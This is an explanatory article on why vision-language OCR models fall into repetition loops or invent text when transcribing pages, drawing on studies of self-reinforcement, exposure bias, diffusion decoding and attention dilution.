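# Repetition loops and invented text when AI models transcribe long documents

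## How a model writes out a page, and the ways it goes wrong

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of text, such as scanned book pages, into text that a computer can search and edit. For most of its history, OCR software recognised characters or lines one at a time. Many current systems are vision-language models, neural networks that take in a whole page image and write out its text from beginning to end. They are accurate on most pages, but on some they stop following the page and either repeat a phrase until they are stopped or write fluent sentences that are not in the original.

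The model OvisOCR2 both invented text and repeated it when given a scan of a blank leaf from an 1881 volume of a Russian entomology journal. It wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times, as van Strien (2026) reports in *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop*. The scan belongs to the *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which compares models on old natural-history books. The output ended only because the run was limited to 16,384 tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are usually word pieces or punctuation marks. If each of the nine words, the full stop and the blank line takes one token, each repetition uses eleven, and 1,489 complete repetitions use 16,379. The remaining five tokens are enough for "The quick brown fox jumps", and the total of 68,519 characters that van Strien gives also places the end of the output at "jumps".

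When Alibaba released OvisOCR2 in July 2026, it had the highest overall score on OmniDocBench v1.6, a benchmark of 1,651 PDF pages, according to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026). In October it still ranked second in the survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*. Its training data may explain part of what happened. Alibaba's filters removed real documents without text and synthetic pages with an empty transcription, so the model probably saw few, if any, blank pages correctly paired with an empty transcription. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *olmOCR 2*, traced invented text on blank pages to a bug at the Allen Institute for AI that had skipped every blank page in training. Fixing the bug and retraining left the overall benchmark score unchanged at 78.5.

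Missing training examples could explain why the model wrote the fox sentence once, but not why it repeated it another 1,489 times, since three other models wrote the same sentence on a blank page once and then stopped.

### From image to text

First, a network called an encoder turns the page image into a list of vectors. Nougat, an early whole-page model from Meta (Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues, 2023), is a simple example. It crops the margins of each page, fits the image into a rectangle of 896 by 672 pixels, and divides it into small patches, with one vector for each. In most current systems, another component then converts these vectors into the format that a pretrained language model accepts. The results are called *visual tokens*, and the part of the model that writes the text uses them throughout.

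That part is the *autoregressive decoder*. It writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary:

p(yₜ | image, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the next token, and its probability depends on the terms to the right of the bar, which are the page image and the tokens already written. The decoder gives each candidate token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. It then adds the new token to the context and repeats the calculation.

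The decoder predicts each token from both the page image and its earlier output, and nothing in the formula fixes how much weight either receives. After "The quick brown", it can assign "fox" a high probability without any help from the page. The decoder also cannot revise a token once it has written it, so a wrong token becomes part of the context for the next one, just as a correct token would. No separate mechanism tracks which lines of the page the decoder has finished.

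The model still needs a rule for choosing a token from these probabilities. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, as Nougat does. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the raw scores by a setting called temperature. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the probabilities, and temperatures above 1 flatten them. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two candidates become about 0.9998 and 0.0002, so sampling almost always picks the same token as greedy decoding. Poznanski and colleagues found that low temperatures tend to give better transcriptions but make repetition more likely.

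The decoder stops when it selects the *end-of-sequence token*, which is an option at every step. On a blank page, it should select this token immediately. In the 1881 case, it started writing instead, and after each "dog." it produced a blank line and another "The" rather than stopping. The three models that wrote only one sentence made the same initial error but selected the end-of-sequence token after that sentence.

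If the model never produces the token that ends its output, the run stops at the *output cap*, the maximum number of tokens that the operator or the software's default allows. Nougat's cap was 4,096. In 20 leaderboard runs that van Strien examined, the caps ranged from 4,096 to 16,384, and two were whatever room the prompt left in the model's context.

Older OCR pipelines such as Tesseract, a widely used open-source system, instead find the lines of text on the page, recognise each line separately and assemble the results. If the detector finds no lines, the recogniser has no input. A misread word in line 3 is not part of the input for line 4. But if the detector misses a line, the later stages can't recover it. Some newer systems combine the two designs by using a layout model to mark out the regions of a page and a vision-language model to transcribe each region in its own short run.

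### Types of failure

A *repetition loop* is output that repeats a token, phrase or passage that the page does not repeat, usually until the output reaches its cap. The fox page is an exact loop, in which every pass is identical. Such loops were the most common failure during the development of the Allen Institute's first model, and *olmOCR* (2025) describes endless repetition of a token, a line or a paragraph. A narrow definition can miss even exact loops. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of OCR on ancient Greek editions, defines repetition collapse as at least five identical tokens in a row. The fox page does not meet that definition because no two adjacent tokens on it are identical.

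Other loops are less regular. Blecher and colleagues saw Nougat alternate between two sentences, sometimes changing a word. A made-up example is "We dried the samples at 60 °C. We weighed them. We dried the samples at 80 °C. We weighed them", and so on to the cap. In counting loops, a number rises with each pass, as in one of van Strien's examples, "779. S", "780. E", "781. S". Nougat sometimes produced counting loops in reference lists, where rising numbers are expected. Nougat could not recover from a loop by itself, and the loops generally began after a mistake.

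A loop can start partway through a page. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 18 OCR configurations on 175 microfilmed pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Some models transcribed a passage correctly and then began repeating text, often where the page had a long row of dots.

*Invented text*, which much of the literature calls hallucination, is fluent output with no counterpart on the page. Gardella and colleagues count a suitable word as a hallucination if nothing in the image supports it, but they treat a worn "e" read as "c" as an ordinary recognition error. In one form of invented text, the invented continuation, models added people to lists of names even though the typing was clear. Models also filled in a region too damaged to read, despite an instruction to write "[ilegible]" in such places. Different models supplied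 different words, which is fairly good evidence that the words came from the models and not from faint traces on the film.

In a plausible substitution, the model replaces a word on the page with a likelier one. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, give the example of a printed "prbolem" that comes out as "problem". They rendered pages of text in which some words had scrambled inner letters, then sorted the errors that each system made on those words. In 59% of its errors, olmOCR 2 restored the original spelling, while two traditional systems, Tesseract and docTR, never did. But olmOCR 2 got only about 5% of the scrambled words wrong, and Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, restored none. The substitutions in the Uruguayan documents were more serious. Models replaced one person's name with another's, and one country with another, mostly where the original was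 perfectly legible.

A model may also make the opposite error, omission, by skipping the opening of a page, the end, or a block in the middle. The remaining text will read smoothly enough to hide the gap. Omission is the typical failure of older systems. On a collection of Arabic manuscripts, *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026) attributes 48% of Tesseract's errors to omission and nearly all the rest to substitution. For the vision-language models Qwen and Fanar-2, omission made up 12% of errors and hallucination about 16%. For QARI-OCR, a model tuned for Arabic, hallucination made up 62%. The categories are heuristic, and each figure is again a share of one system's own errors, so it doesn't show how many errors the system made.

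Finally, a transcription can be correct but incomplete because the model reached the token cap before finishing the page. In one set of historical newspapers, 190 pages hit a cap of 16,384 tokens. Van Strien found that fewer than half of them were loops, and the rest had more text than the cap allowed. A higher cap would let the model finish those longer pages, but it would only make the loops longer. Programs can often distinguish loops from long pages using the saved text.

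### Four meanings of length

People often say that models fail on "long" documents, but "long" can refer to four quantities. *Position in the output* is the number of tokens the decoder has written so far. The *amount of text on the page* is fixed before any model processes it. The *number of pages in a run* depends on how the operator feeds in the document. In *one-pass transcription* the model receives many pages at once and writes them all out in a single run, while in *page-by-page transcription* it processes each page separately, with no memory of the others. The fourth quantity, the *output cap*, is a setting. The table compares the 1881 leaf with a page of about 1,400 tokens, the average that Blecher and colleagues give for Nougat, and with a hypothetical run of fifty such pages.

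| | Blank 1881 leaf, OvisOCR2 | Average page, Nougat | Fifty average pages in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position in the output | 16,384 | about 1,400 | about 70,000 |
| Correct text per page, in tokens | 0 | about 1,400 | about 1,400 |
| Pages in the run | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Output cap | 16,384 | 4,096 | at least 70,000 needed |

The output for the blank leaf is very long even though the leaf has no text. Output length and text length are usually harder to separate. A dense newspaper page contains more text than a title page, so the decoder reaches later positions, but the page also tends to have smaller type and more columns. If a model fails more often on such pages, we can't tell from the failure count alone whether position or content is responsible. A loop also makes the output long after something has already gone wrong, so long outputs will be associated with failure even if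 length never caused one.

### Edit distance and character error rate

The standard measure of a transcription is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the correct text. The character error rate (CER) divides this by the number of characters in the correct text:

CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the correct text

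If the page has "prbolem" and the output has "problem", correcting the output takes two substitutions, so the character error rate (CER) is 2/7, or 29%. Word error rate applies the same formula to whole words, and here it would be 100%.

On a full page of 2,000 characters, the same two characters give a CER of only 0.1%. An invented name of twelve characters, added to a list of 3,000, adds 0.4 percentage points. That is less than a light scattering of misread letters would add, although for a historian the name may be the worst error on the page. Loops, by contrast, inflate the CER. If a model transcribes a page of 2,000 characters perfectly and then loops for another 60,000, the CER is 3,000%. For a blank page, the formula divides by zero. Some authors avoid both problems by dividing by the length of the longer text, as Lee and colleagues do in their similarity score. The looping page then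 has an error of 97%, and the invented text on the blank leaf has an error of exactly 100%.

A few disastrous pages can raise a system's mean CER enough to change its ranking. In the Uruguayan test, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had the best median CER, 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17%. The older system docTR had a much worse median, 5.74%, but a slightly better mean, 10.23%. The mean does not show whether the bad pages were loops or omissions. Counting inserted words separately does not fully solve this. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of barely legible text, found that a few runaway loops dominated such counts. On a set of video frames, an unmodified model with 4 billion parameters inserted 1.83 words for every word present.

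Edit distance can also penalise correct output. Poznanski and colleagues point out that a floating caption may correctly come before or after the main passage, yet edit distance heavily penalises one of the two placements. They prefer pass-or-fail tests, such as checking that a given phrase appears or that a long repetition is absent.

### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations for why a decoder stops following the page and then keeps writing. One is that each time a phrase appears in the output, it becomes more likely to appear again, until the end-of-sequence token is too unlikely to be chosen. Another is that the *language prior*, meaning the decoder's predictions from language patterns alone, outweighs the image, so the model continues its own text instead of transcribing the page. The third is that difficult content causes the failures, rather than length. Blank leaves,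 rows of dots and tiny print would then cause failures wherever they occur, and long documents would fail more often mainly because they contain more of them.

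## First explanation: repetition feeds itself

Language models got stuck in loops before developers connected them to page images. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 Large, a text-only model from OpenAI, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. They used beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one overall. The model credited a study to the National Autonomous University of Mexico, then repeated the university's name again and again, with no scan, print or layout that could have caused the loop.

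### How a repeated phrase gains probability

Holtzman and colleagues found that when the context repeated "I don't know", the model gave each new copy a higher probability than the last. The same happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length, including strings of random words. This rise in a phrase's probability with each repetition is called *self-reinforcement*.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect in more detail. They trained a model on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia, and took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, plus 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each sentence 100 times in the model's context and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For the sentence "I love oranges", for instance, the comparison is between

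P(oranges | I love oranges. I love) and P(oranges | I love)

After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the token probabilities had risen, even in the random strings. They kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. The probabilities rose faster for real sentences than for random ones, and fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such high-probability sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeating its own output.

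Part of this rise is sensible prediction. People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row (the rate in Wikitext-103 is 0.02%), but a text that already contains a sentence five times is probably a chorus, a form or spam, so a sixth copy is a fair guess. However, copies in the context look the same whether they came from the page or from a decoder mistake, and the model could tell them apart only by using the image.

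Greedy decoding writes only the most probable token, so it will still pass over a token whose probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the rise alone won't make a loop. Xu and colleagues therefore also counted the tokens that had both risen in probability and become the most probable choice. The share of such tokens also grew with the number of copies.

### From high probability to an endless loop

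Suppose a model has just written a sentence of ten tokens, and each token of the next copy has probability p. If the model samples, it copies the whole sentence with probability q = p¹⁰. As long as q stays constant, the expected number of further copies is

q + q² + q³ + … = q / (1 − q)

| Probability of copying each token | Probability of copying the sentence | Average number of further copies |
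|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 99 |

Increasing p from 0.90 to 0.999 makes the average loop more than 180 times as long. Self-reinforcement raises p with each copy until it reaches its ceiling, so the loop becomes harder to leave as it repeats.

The fox page shows how high that ceiling may be. After its first sentence, the model wrote another 16,373 tokens without departing from the pattern. A model that sampled its tokens would need a copy probability of about 0.99996 per token to have a 50% chance of doing that.

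Low temperatures have a similar effect. Suppose the copied token has probability 0.90 and a single rival has 0.10, giving odds of 9 to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds become 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, and the expected number of further copies rises from 0.5 to about 350 million.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it can pick a copied token with a probability of only 0.4 if every other token has less. If the copied token is the most probable at every position in a ten-token phrase, the model writes the phrase again, which usually raises the same ten probabilities further. The page image is the same at every step, so it supplies no new information that could break the cycle.

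The probabilities at each step add up to 1, so if the copied token has 0.99, the end-of-sequence token has at most 0.01. The end-of-sequence token should be most likely after a full stop, where texts do end. But by the 1,000th "dog." on the fox page, the context contained 999 cases in which a blank line and another "The" followed "dog.", and none in which the text ended there. The same copying that makes "quick" likely after "The" also makes a new line likely after "dog."

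Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, showed with a much simpler model why greedy decoding can go on for ever. Theirs is a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Under greedy decoding, each word then has exactly one successor. The vocabulary is finite, so the text must either reach the end token or return to a word it has already used, and from that word it will follow the same route again. Their measure of repetition is

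R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The matrix B holds the probability of moving from each word to every other word, leaving out the end token. The trace, tr(B²ᵏ), adds up the probabilities of being back at the starting word after 2k steps, and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. When many words can follow, the denominator grows quickly and R stays small. Under greedy decoding, ζn is 1 and R can be infinite. A more probable end token lowers the paper's upper limit on R.

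Fu and colleagues attribute repetition to language itself. Many words lead with high probability to the same next word, which the researchers call a high-inflow word, so a text can easily return to it.

Xu and colleagues object that real models look much further back than one word. A chain with a one-word memory gives "oranges" the same probability after "love" on the hundredth copy as on the first, so it can't show self-reinforcement. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models whose probabilities vary from step to step, but the proof assumes that the variations are independent and average out to zero, whereas self-reinforcement pushes them in one direction. The chain shows that greedy decoding can loop without feedback, and the measurements show that real models have the feedback as well.

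### Where the feedback comes from

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) looked for the origin of repetition in the training data. They sorted the passages in each of five text collections by how often they repeated the same word pairs, divided each collection into six parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition, and their output contained more than ten times as much of it as their training data.

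The researchers then changed how the model was trained. A model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens, and they randomly hid repeated phrases from it so that the model could not learn to predict a word by copying it. On Wikitext-103, this reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences in greedy output from 32.64% to 2.14%, compared with 0.28% in human text. Hiding an equal number of random tokens only reduced it to 22.66%. This is good evidence that models learn to loop from ordinary, legitimate repetition in the training text.

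The treated model also became worse at predicting real text, because copying earlier text is often correct. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.98 to 28.26. When Li and colleagues masked the earlier appearances of a topic word, the model gave that word a noticeably lower probability. The probability of grammatical words hardly changed. Copying less is a particular problem in transcription, because tables, forms and reference lists contain repetition that the model has to reproduce.

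Li and colleagues describe self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetitive text, which explains where the feedback comes from without disputing that it occurs. Their work more seriously challenges the emphasis on high-inflow words. Fu and colleagues had reduced repetition by merging high-inflow word pairs into single vocabulary entries. Li and colleagues merged only those pairs that also repeated within a sentence, about a quarter as much text, and got a similar improvement. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs made repetition worse.

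Larger models repeated less, but the gains shrank with size, and a model with 66 billion parameters still repeated a great deal. The data used for further training mattered more. Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, repeated 47.79% of its word pairs before further training. The share fell to 15.08% after training on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, and rose to 54.10% after training on more repetitive text from Wikipedia.

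Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, searched for the source of repetition inside three models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity into separate "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They measured how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" rather than "Jackson" after inputs such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack". Middle and final layers contributed most. They amplified individual features in those layers and labelled the ones that produced repetitive text "repetition features".

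Amplifying these features increases repetition partly because the researchers chose them for that effect. Switching them off is a better test, and Yao and colleagues report that this reduced repetition without harming the model's performance. So specific components probably cause the copying, at least in the models they studied.

### Exposure bias and the loops in Nougat

All of these experiments used text-only models, most of them writing freely, and transcription leaves a model much less freedom. Holtzman and colleagues noted that repetition is less of a problem when the input largely fixes the output, as in translation. Xu and colleagues trained models to avoid repetition and found that a mild penalty worked best for summaries, while free continuation needed a strong one. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small OCR models, still applies self-reinforcement to OCR and argues that loops are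 more than a fault of the decoding rule. It relies on earlier work with language models for its account of the feedback.

Nougat (Blecher et al., 2023) provides early evidence from transcription. The model looped on 1.5% of the test pages, and more often on documents unlike the research papers it was trained on. Text in non-Latin scripts set off loops immediately. A mistake usually came before the loop, and it could be small. On one scanned page, the model wrote another comma where it should have written a dot, and then began to repeat itself.

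This sequence fits *exposure bias*, a mismatch between training and use. During training, a decoder normally predicts each token from the correct preceding text. In use, it predicts from its own output, including any mistakes. One wrong token can therefore put it in a situation that training never covered, which makes the next error more likely.

Blecher and colleagues replaced occasional tokens in the training text with random ones, so that Nougat could practise continuing after an error. Each example had a 10% chance of a first replacement, and each replacement had a 10% chance of being followed by another, which should leave about nine examples in ten unchanged. Even so, they report significantly fewer loops, and failed conversions of unfamiliar documents fell by 32%. Loops remained enough of a problem that they also built a detector for them.

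The improvement supports exposure bias, but it has another possible explanation. A model trained with occasional errors in the preceding text may learn to rely more on the image, which would also help if the language prior were the real problem.

Exposure bias also can't be the whole explanation for loops. When Li and colleagues hid repeated phrases from a model during training, it still learned from correct text in the usual way, but it rarely repeated itself. Xu and colleagues also discuss a 2021 experiment by Tianxing He and colleagues, in which a language model was given its own repetitive sentences as context and then wrote good text. However, that experiment used sampling, which gives a model a chance to leave a loop that it wouldn't have with greedy decoding. Exposure bias probably helps explain why a small mistake can turn into a large one, but learned copying better explains why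 the large mistake is so often a loop.

### Models that do not write from left to right

If writing from left to right caused the loops, a model that fills in text in another order should avoid them. This can be checked with masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks, predict all of them at once, keep the most confident predictions, and repeat until no blanks are left. Each prediction can use text on both sides.

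Dong, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MinerU-Diffusion*, blame left-to-right decoding for invented text and accumulating errors in OCR, and propose diffusion instead. However, their tests show that changing the decoding order does not prevent repetition. A fully parallel diffusion model requires choosing the number of positions in advance, and they compared three settings for this number on three tables.

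| | 256 positions | 512 positions | 1,024 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short table | repeats empty rows | repeats empty rows | repeats far more |
| Medium table | correct | correct | adds repeated rows at the end |
| Long table | cuts the table off | cuts the table off | reaches the end, then repeats the last record |

These three examples don't measure a failure rate, but at the longest setting the output was much like an ordinary loop. The model transcribed the content, then filled the remaining space with copies.

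Dong and colleagues reduced repetition by dividing the output into blocks. Their system fills 32 positions in parallel, then moves on to the next 32, until the text ends. This restores some left-to-right order, which should have increased repetition if that order were the cause.

Blocks probably help because they let the model stop after any block instead of filling a fixed space. In *DODO*, Man, Deutch and colleagues (2026) report that their diffusion model without blocks had an edit distance of 0.100 when they supplied the correct text length, but 0.834 when it had to work with 8,192 positions. A version they trained with blocks reached 0.067 without being given the length. They did not count repetitions separately, so these errors may include other invented text and misplaced passages.

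Diffusion models can also start repeating when developers use caching to speed them up. These models normally recompute the internal vectors for every token at every step, and caching saves time by reusing vectors from earlier steps. In *Context Tokens Are Anchors*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested caching in diffusion models that answer questions about images. The share of answers containing the same token twice in a row was 0% when the model recomputed the vectors for its output tokens at every step, 79.9% when it did so every third step, and 89.7% when it did so every seventh step. Reusing the vectors for the image and the question had no effect.

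A single doubled word is enough to count towards these percentages, so they don't measure how often models loop. The example from Zhao and colleagues contains "the the" and "of of" but is otherwise a normal description that ends where it should. The internal signs differ too. Xu and colleagues saw the probability of repeated tokens climb, whereas Zhao and colleagues found high entropy around repeated tokens, meaning the model spread its probability over many options. Caching therefore seems to cause repetition in a different way, perhaps because neighbouring positions rely on outdated information about each other.

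Outdated vectors can ruin a transcription as well. When Man and colleagues added caching to a model not trained for it, the edit distance rose from 0.067 to 0.805. With suitable training, a cached model reached 0.069.

So repetition does not require left-to-right writing, although the measurements of self-reinforcement come from left-to-right models. Like autoregressive decoders, diffusion models of this type never revise a token after filling it in, and their later predictions depend on it. Both designs also have trouble recognising the end of the text. These shared properties are more plausible causes of repetition than the direction of writing.

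### The first error and text that does not repeat

Self-reinforcement can only act on text that is already in the context. Any correctly transcribed sentence could start a loop, yet Nougat completed 98.5% of its test pages without one, so something else must determine when a loop begins.

Xu and colleagues tested a model trained with an earlier method designed to favour words that the text has not yet used. The method cut the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 5.2%. But when they fed the model repeated sentences, the probabilities of those sentences still rose with each copy. The training apparently led the model to start fewer loops, but it did not remove the feedback that keeps a loop going.

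Some pages already contain repetition. If a table has twenty identical entries, even a perfect transcription fills the context with copies. Self-reinforcement then predicts that the model will often keep repeating the entry after the table ends, even if the print is clear. The loops that began at rows of dots in the Uruguayan archive fit this prediction, but difficult content could also explain them.

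Counting loops are harder to explain. Xu and colleagues' experiment used identical copies, but in "779. S", "780. E" both the number and the letter change. Only the pattern of number, full stop and letter repeats, and their measurements do not show whether such patterns reinforce themselves in the same way.

Self-reinforcement may well explain why OvisOCR2 kept writing about the fox on the blank 1881 leaf, but not why four models wrote the sentence at all. It also does not explain why models added people to clearly typed lists of names in the Uruguayan documents, since an added name that appears nowhere else has no earlier copy to raise its probability. Exposure bias could explain why one invented name led to another, but not why the decoder wrote the first one, which was not in the image.

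## Second explanation: language expectations displace the image

According to the second explanation, a decoder stops following the page when its language prior influences the next token more than the image does. The names that models added to the Uruguayan lists probably came from patterns the decoder had learned from text. The same is likely true of the fox sentence on the blank leaf. Printers and designers have long used that sentence to display typefaces, and a page without text contains nothing to rule it out.

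This explanation contains two claims. The model's language expectations can outweigh the image at a single word, and their influence may also grow as the output gets longer. Only the second effect would make errors more likely per word in a long transcription than in a short one.

### Captions that drift away from the picture

The best-known evidence for a growing influence comes from models that describe photographs. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, had an open vision-language model called LLaVA write captions. They then compared two sets of probabilities for each next token:

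D = distance between p(next token | image, text so far) and p(next token | text so far)

Their main distance measure is 0 when the two sets are identical, meaning the image made no difference to the prediction, and 1 when they have no token in common. Suppose a model gives the surname Silva a probability of 0.1 and Sosa 0.9 without the image, and the reverse with it. The distance is then 0.63.

In LLaVA's captions, the average distance shrank as the text grew. Objects not in the photograph were rare near the start of a caption and more common later. Favero and colleagues concluded that the image gradually loses influence to the language prior.

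A small distance can also be harmless. After "Peanut bu", a model can finish "butter" without the image. Favero and colleagues acknowledge that the decline is not a problem if the caption already contains everything relevant in the picture.

They also tried to reverse the decline. Their method, M3ID, favours tokens that the image makes more likely, and does so more strongly as the text grows:

corrected score = log p(with image) + (e^(λt) − 1) × [log p(with image) − log p(without image)]

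Here t is the number of tokens written so far and λ sets how quickly the correction grows. The method makes no correction when the model is already confident. In captions from the larger of two LLaVA models, it reduced the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image from 7.4% to 5.5%. A method with a constant correction reached 6.5%, which modestly supports the idea that the correction should grow.

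However, the formula only suits short texts. At λ = 0.02, the best setting in tests on the smaller model, the multiplier is 1.7 after 50 tokens, 6.4 after 100 and about 485 million after 1,000. Too strong a correction also makes a model leave out things that are both predictable and real, such as the man holding a dog's leash. In a transcription, the model could skip ordinary words that are plainly on the page.

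Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, found a similar drift in 16,000 captions from another model, InstructBLIP. The passages that human annotators had marked as inaccurate came mostly late in the captions. The researchers also had LLaVA generate 500 captions, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the picture. In about 10% of cases it answered no, and separate object detectors tended to agree. The model could apparently extract the right information from the image but had generated something else.

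Their other findings fit less well with a steady decline in the image's influence. In one caption they analysed token by token, the first words of each sentence depended most on the image, and the rest followed largely from the preceding text. If that pattern is general, the image's influence rises at the start of each sentence and then falls. They also noticed that LLaVA followed a template, opening with "This image features" and later adding a paragraph that began "In addition to". A model that has already described everything in a simple picture may invent objects to complete the template.

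A caption may cover the main content of a photograph in two sentences, but a transcription must take new words from the page until the last line. Training on full pages also penalises a wrong token at position 1,400 as much as one at position 10, and a model can rarely guess names, numbers or new sentences at either position without the image. The caption experiments show that reliance on the image can fade, but these differences make them weak evidence that it fades in OCR.

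### Invented words with weak links to earlier text

If models invent things because they rely too much on their own text, invented words should have strong links to earlier output. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, found the opposite. They measured how strongly each earlier output token influenced the next one. An attention weight, A, shows how much the model draws on an earlier token, but not whether this matters for the result. They therefore multiplied it by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the prediction error L:

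saliency = |A × ∂L/∂A|

An earlier token has zero saliency if changing its attention weight would make no difference, even if that weight is large. The attention heads in a layer work in parallel, and each distributes attention in its own way. The researchers combined the saliency values from all the heads in a layer.

In captions from Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, correct words had stronger saliency links to recent output than invented words did. In a description of a room, for example, the correct word "wallpaper" had strong links to the words before it, while the incorrect "blue" had almost none.

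Zhang and colleagues then strengthened these links by increasing the model's attention to its most recent output and rejecting candidate tokens whose saliency was below 60% of the recent average. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Setting | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 48.0% | 13.9% |
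| 15% more attention to recent output | 38.4% | 10.2% |
| 15% more attention, plus rejection | 35.6% | 8.2% |
| Double attention, plus rejection | 50.2% | 20.9% |

Slightly increasing the model's attention to earlier text improved the captions, but doubling it made them worse than the unmodified model's. Qwen2-VL showed the same pattern. The decline may mean that the model had begun to rely too much on its own text and too little on the image, though such a large change could also disrupt the model in other ways.

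The saliency measure covers links to earlier output but not to the image, so its results don't directly contradict Favero and colleagues. An invented word could have weak links to both if it came from general expectations, such as what rooms contain. But the results do count against the simple explanation that the model's own text replaces the image.

The captions averaged about 100 tokens, and applying the result to transcription takes some guesswork. A decoder copying a page needs its earlier output to find its place. Weak links to that output could make it skip or repeat a line. Stronger links could prevent this but could also make a loop more likely to start.

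### How attention can thin out

The way attention works gives a reason to expect the image to lose influence. An attention head assigns a score s to every position in the context, both visual tokens and text, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Each new output token adds a term to the sum, which leaves less weight for the other tokens. If all the scores are equal, 256 visual tokens hold 50% of the attention after 256 output tokens, but 9% after 2,560. This effect is called *attention dilution*.

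Equal scores are unrealistic, because an attention head that reads text should score the relevant part of the image much higher than the rest. Suppose one visual token scores 10 above all the others. Its weight is then e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n), where n is the number of other tokens.

| Competing tokens | Weight of the relevant visual token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 18% |

A larger lead can make up for the extra competitors. The relevant token would need a lead of 12.3 instead of 10 to keep its 96% against 10,000 tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives the general rule that the lead must grow with the logarithm of the context length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores have fixed upper and lower limits, every weight must approach zero as the context grows. Dilution is then unavoidable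 in a long enough context, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a page is long enough.

The effect may be small for a single page, since attention is already split among the visual tokens before the model writes anything. If a page takes up 4,096 visual tokens and the relevant one leads by 10, its weight is 84% at the start and 80% after 1,400 output tokens. It falls to 52% only after 16,384 tokens, the full length of the fox output, but that output had already gone wrong in its first sentence.

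A smaller weight doesn't have to change the output, either. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a model can learn to cancel the contribution of irrelevant tokens, and a later normalisation step can restore the strength of the relevant signal. However, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dilution as the cause of failures in searching contexts of about a million tokens. One remedy it studies multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length. But that task is text search, over contexts far longer than a page.

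### Where OCR models direct their attention

Attention in OCR models can be very precise. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that put their largest weight, among all visual and text positions, on the characters the model was writing. They found a small, stable set in each of three specialised OCR models. When they disabled the heads for tables in GLM-OCR, its score on a scale from 0 to 1 dropped by 0.903. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers lowered it by 0.032.

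Many of these heads also copy from text. In the general-purpose model Qwen2-VL, Huangfu and colleagues separately ranked the heads that retrieve a hidden passage from a long text. Between 13 and 17 of the top 20 were also among the top 20 for OCR, depending on whether the image contained text, tables or formulas. This suggests a connection with self-reinforcement. If the same heads can copy from the page and from earlier output, a loop could start when their attention shifts from the page to that output.

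Huangfu and colleagues did not study loops, and their method would have excluded them. They scored only tokens that the model had transcribed correctly, and they discarded outputs that reached the length cap, which was 96 tokens for plain text in the specialised models. Their results describe successful reading over a few lines, not what happens thousands of tokens later.

In *FastOCR*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that, on full pages, a few layers directed 42.2% of their attention to the image, compared with 14.3% in the others, and that the focus moved gradually across the page from word to word. When they limited most layers to the 5% of visual tokens that the few image-focused layers selected at each step, Qwen2.5-VL kept 98% of its benchmark score. Methods that permanently discarded tokens kept 10% to 58% with the same amount of computation.

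The total share of attention on the image is therefore a poor guide to how well a model is reading, because a small share in the right place can be enough. Tang and colleagues also report that the same layers stay focused on the image throughout generation, but their supporting plot covers 50 steps on a single page.

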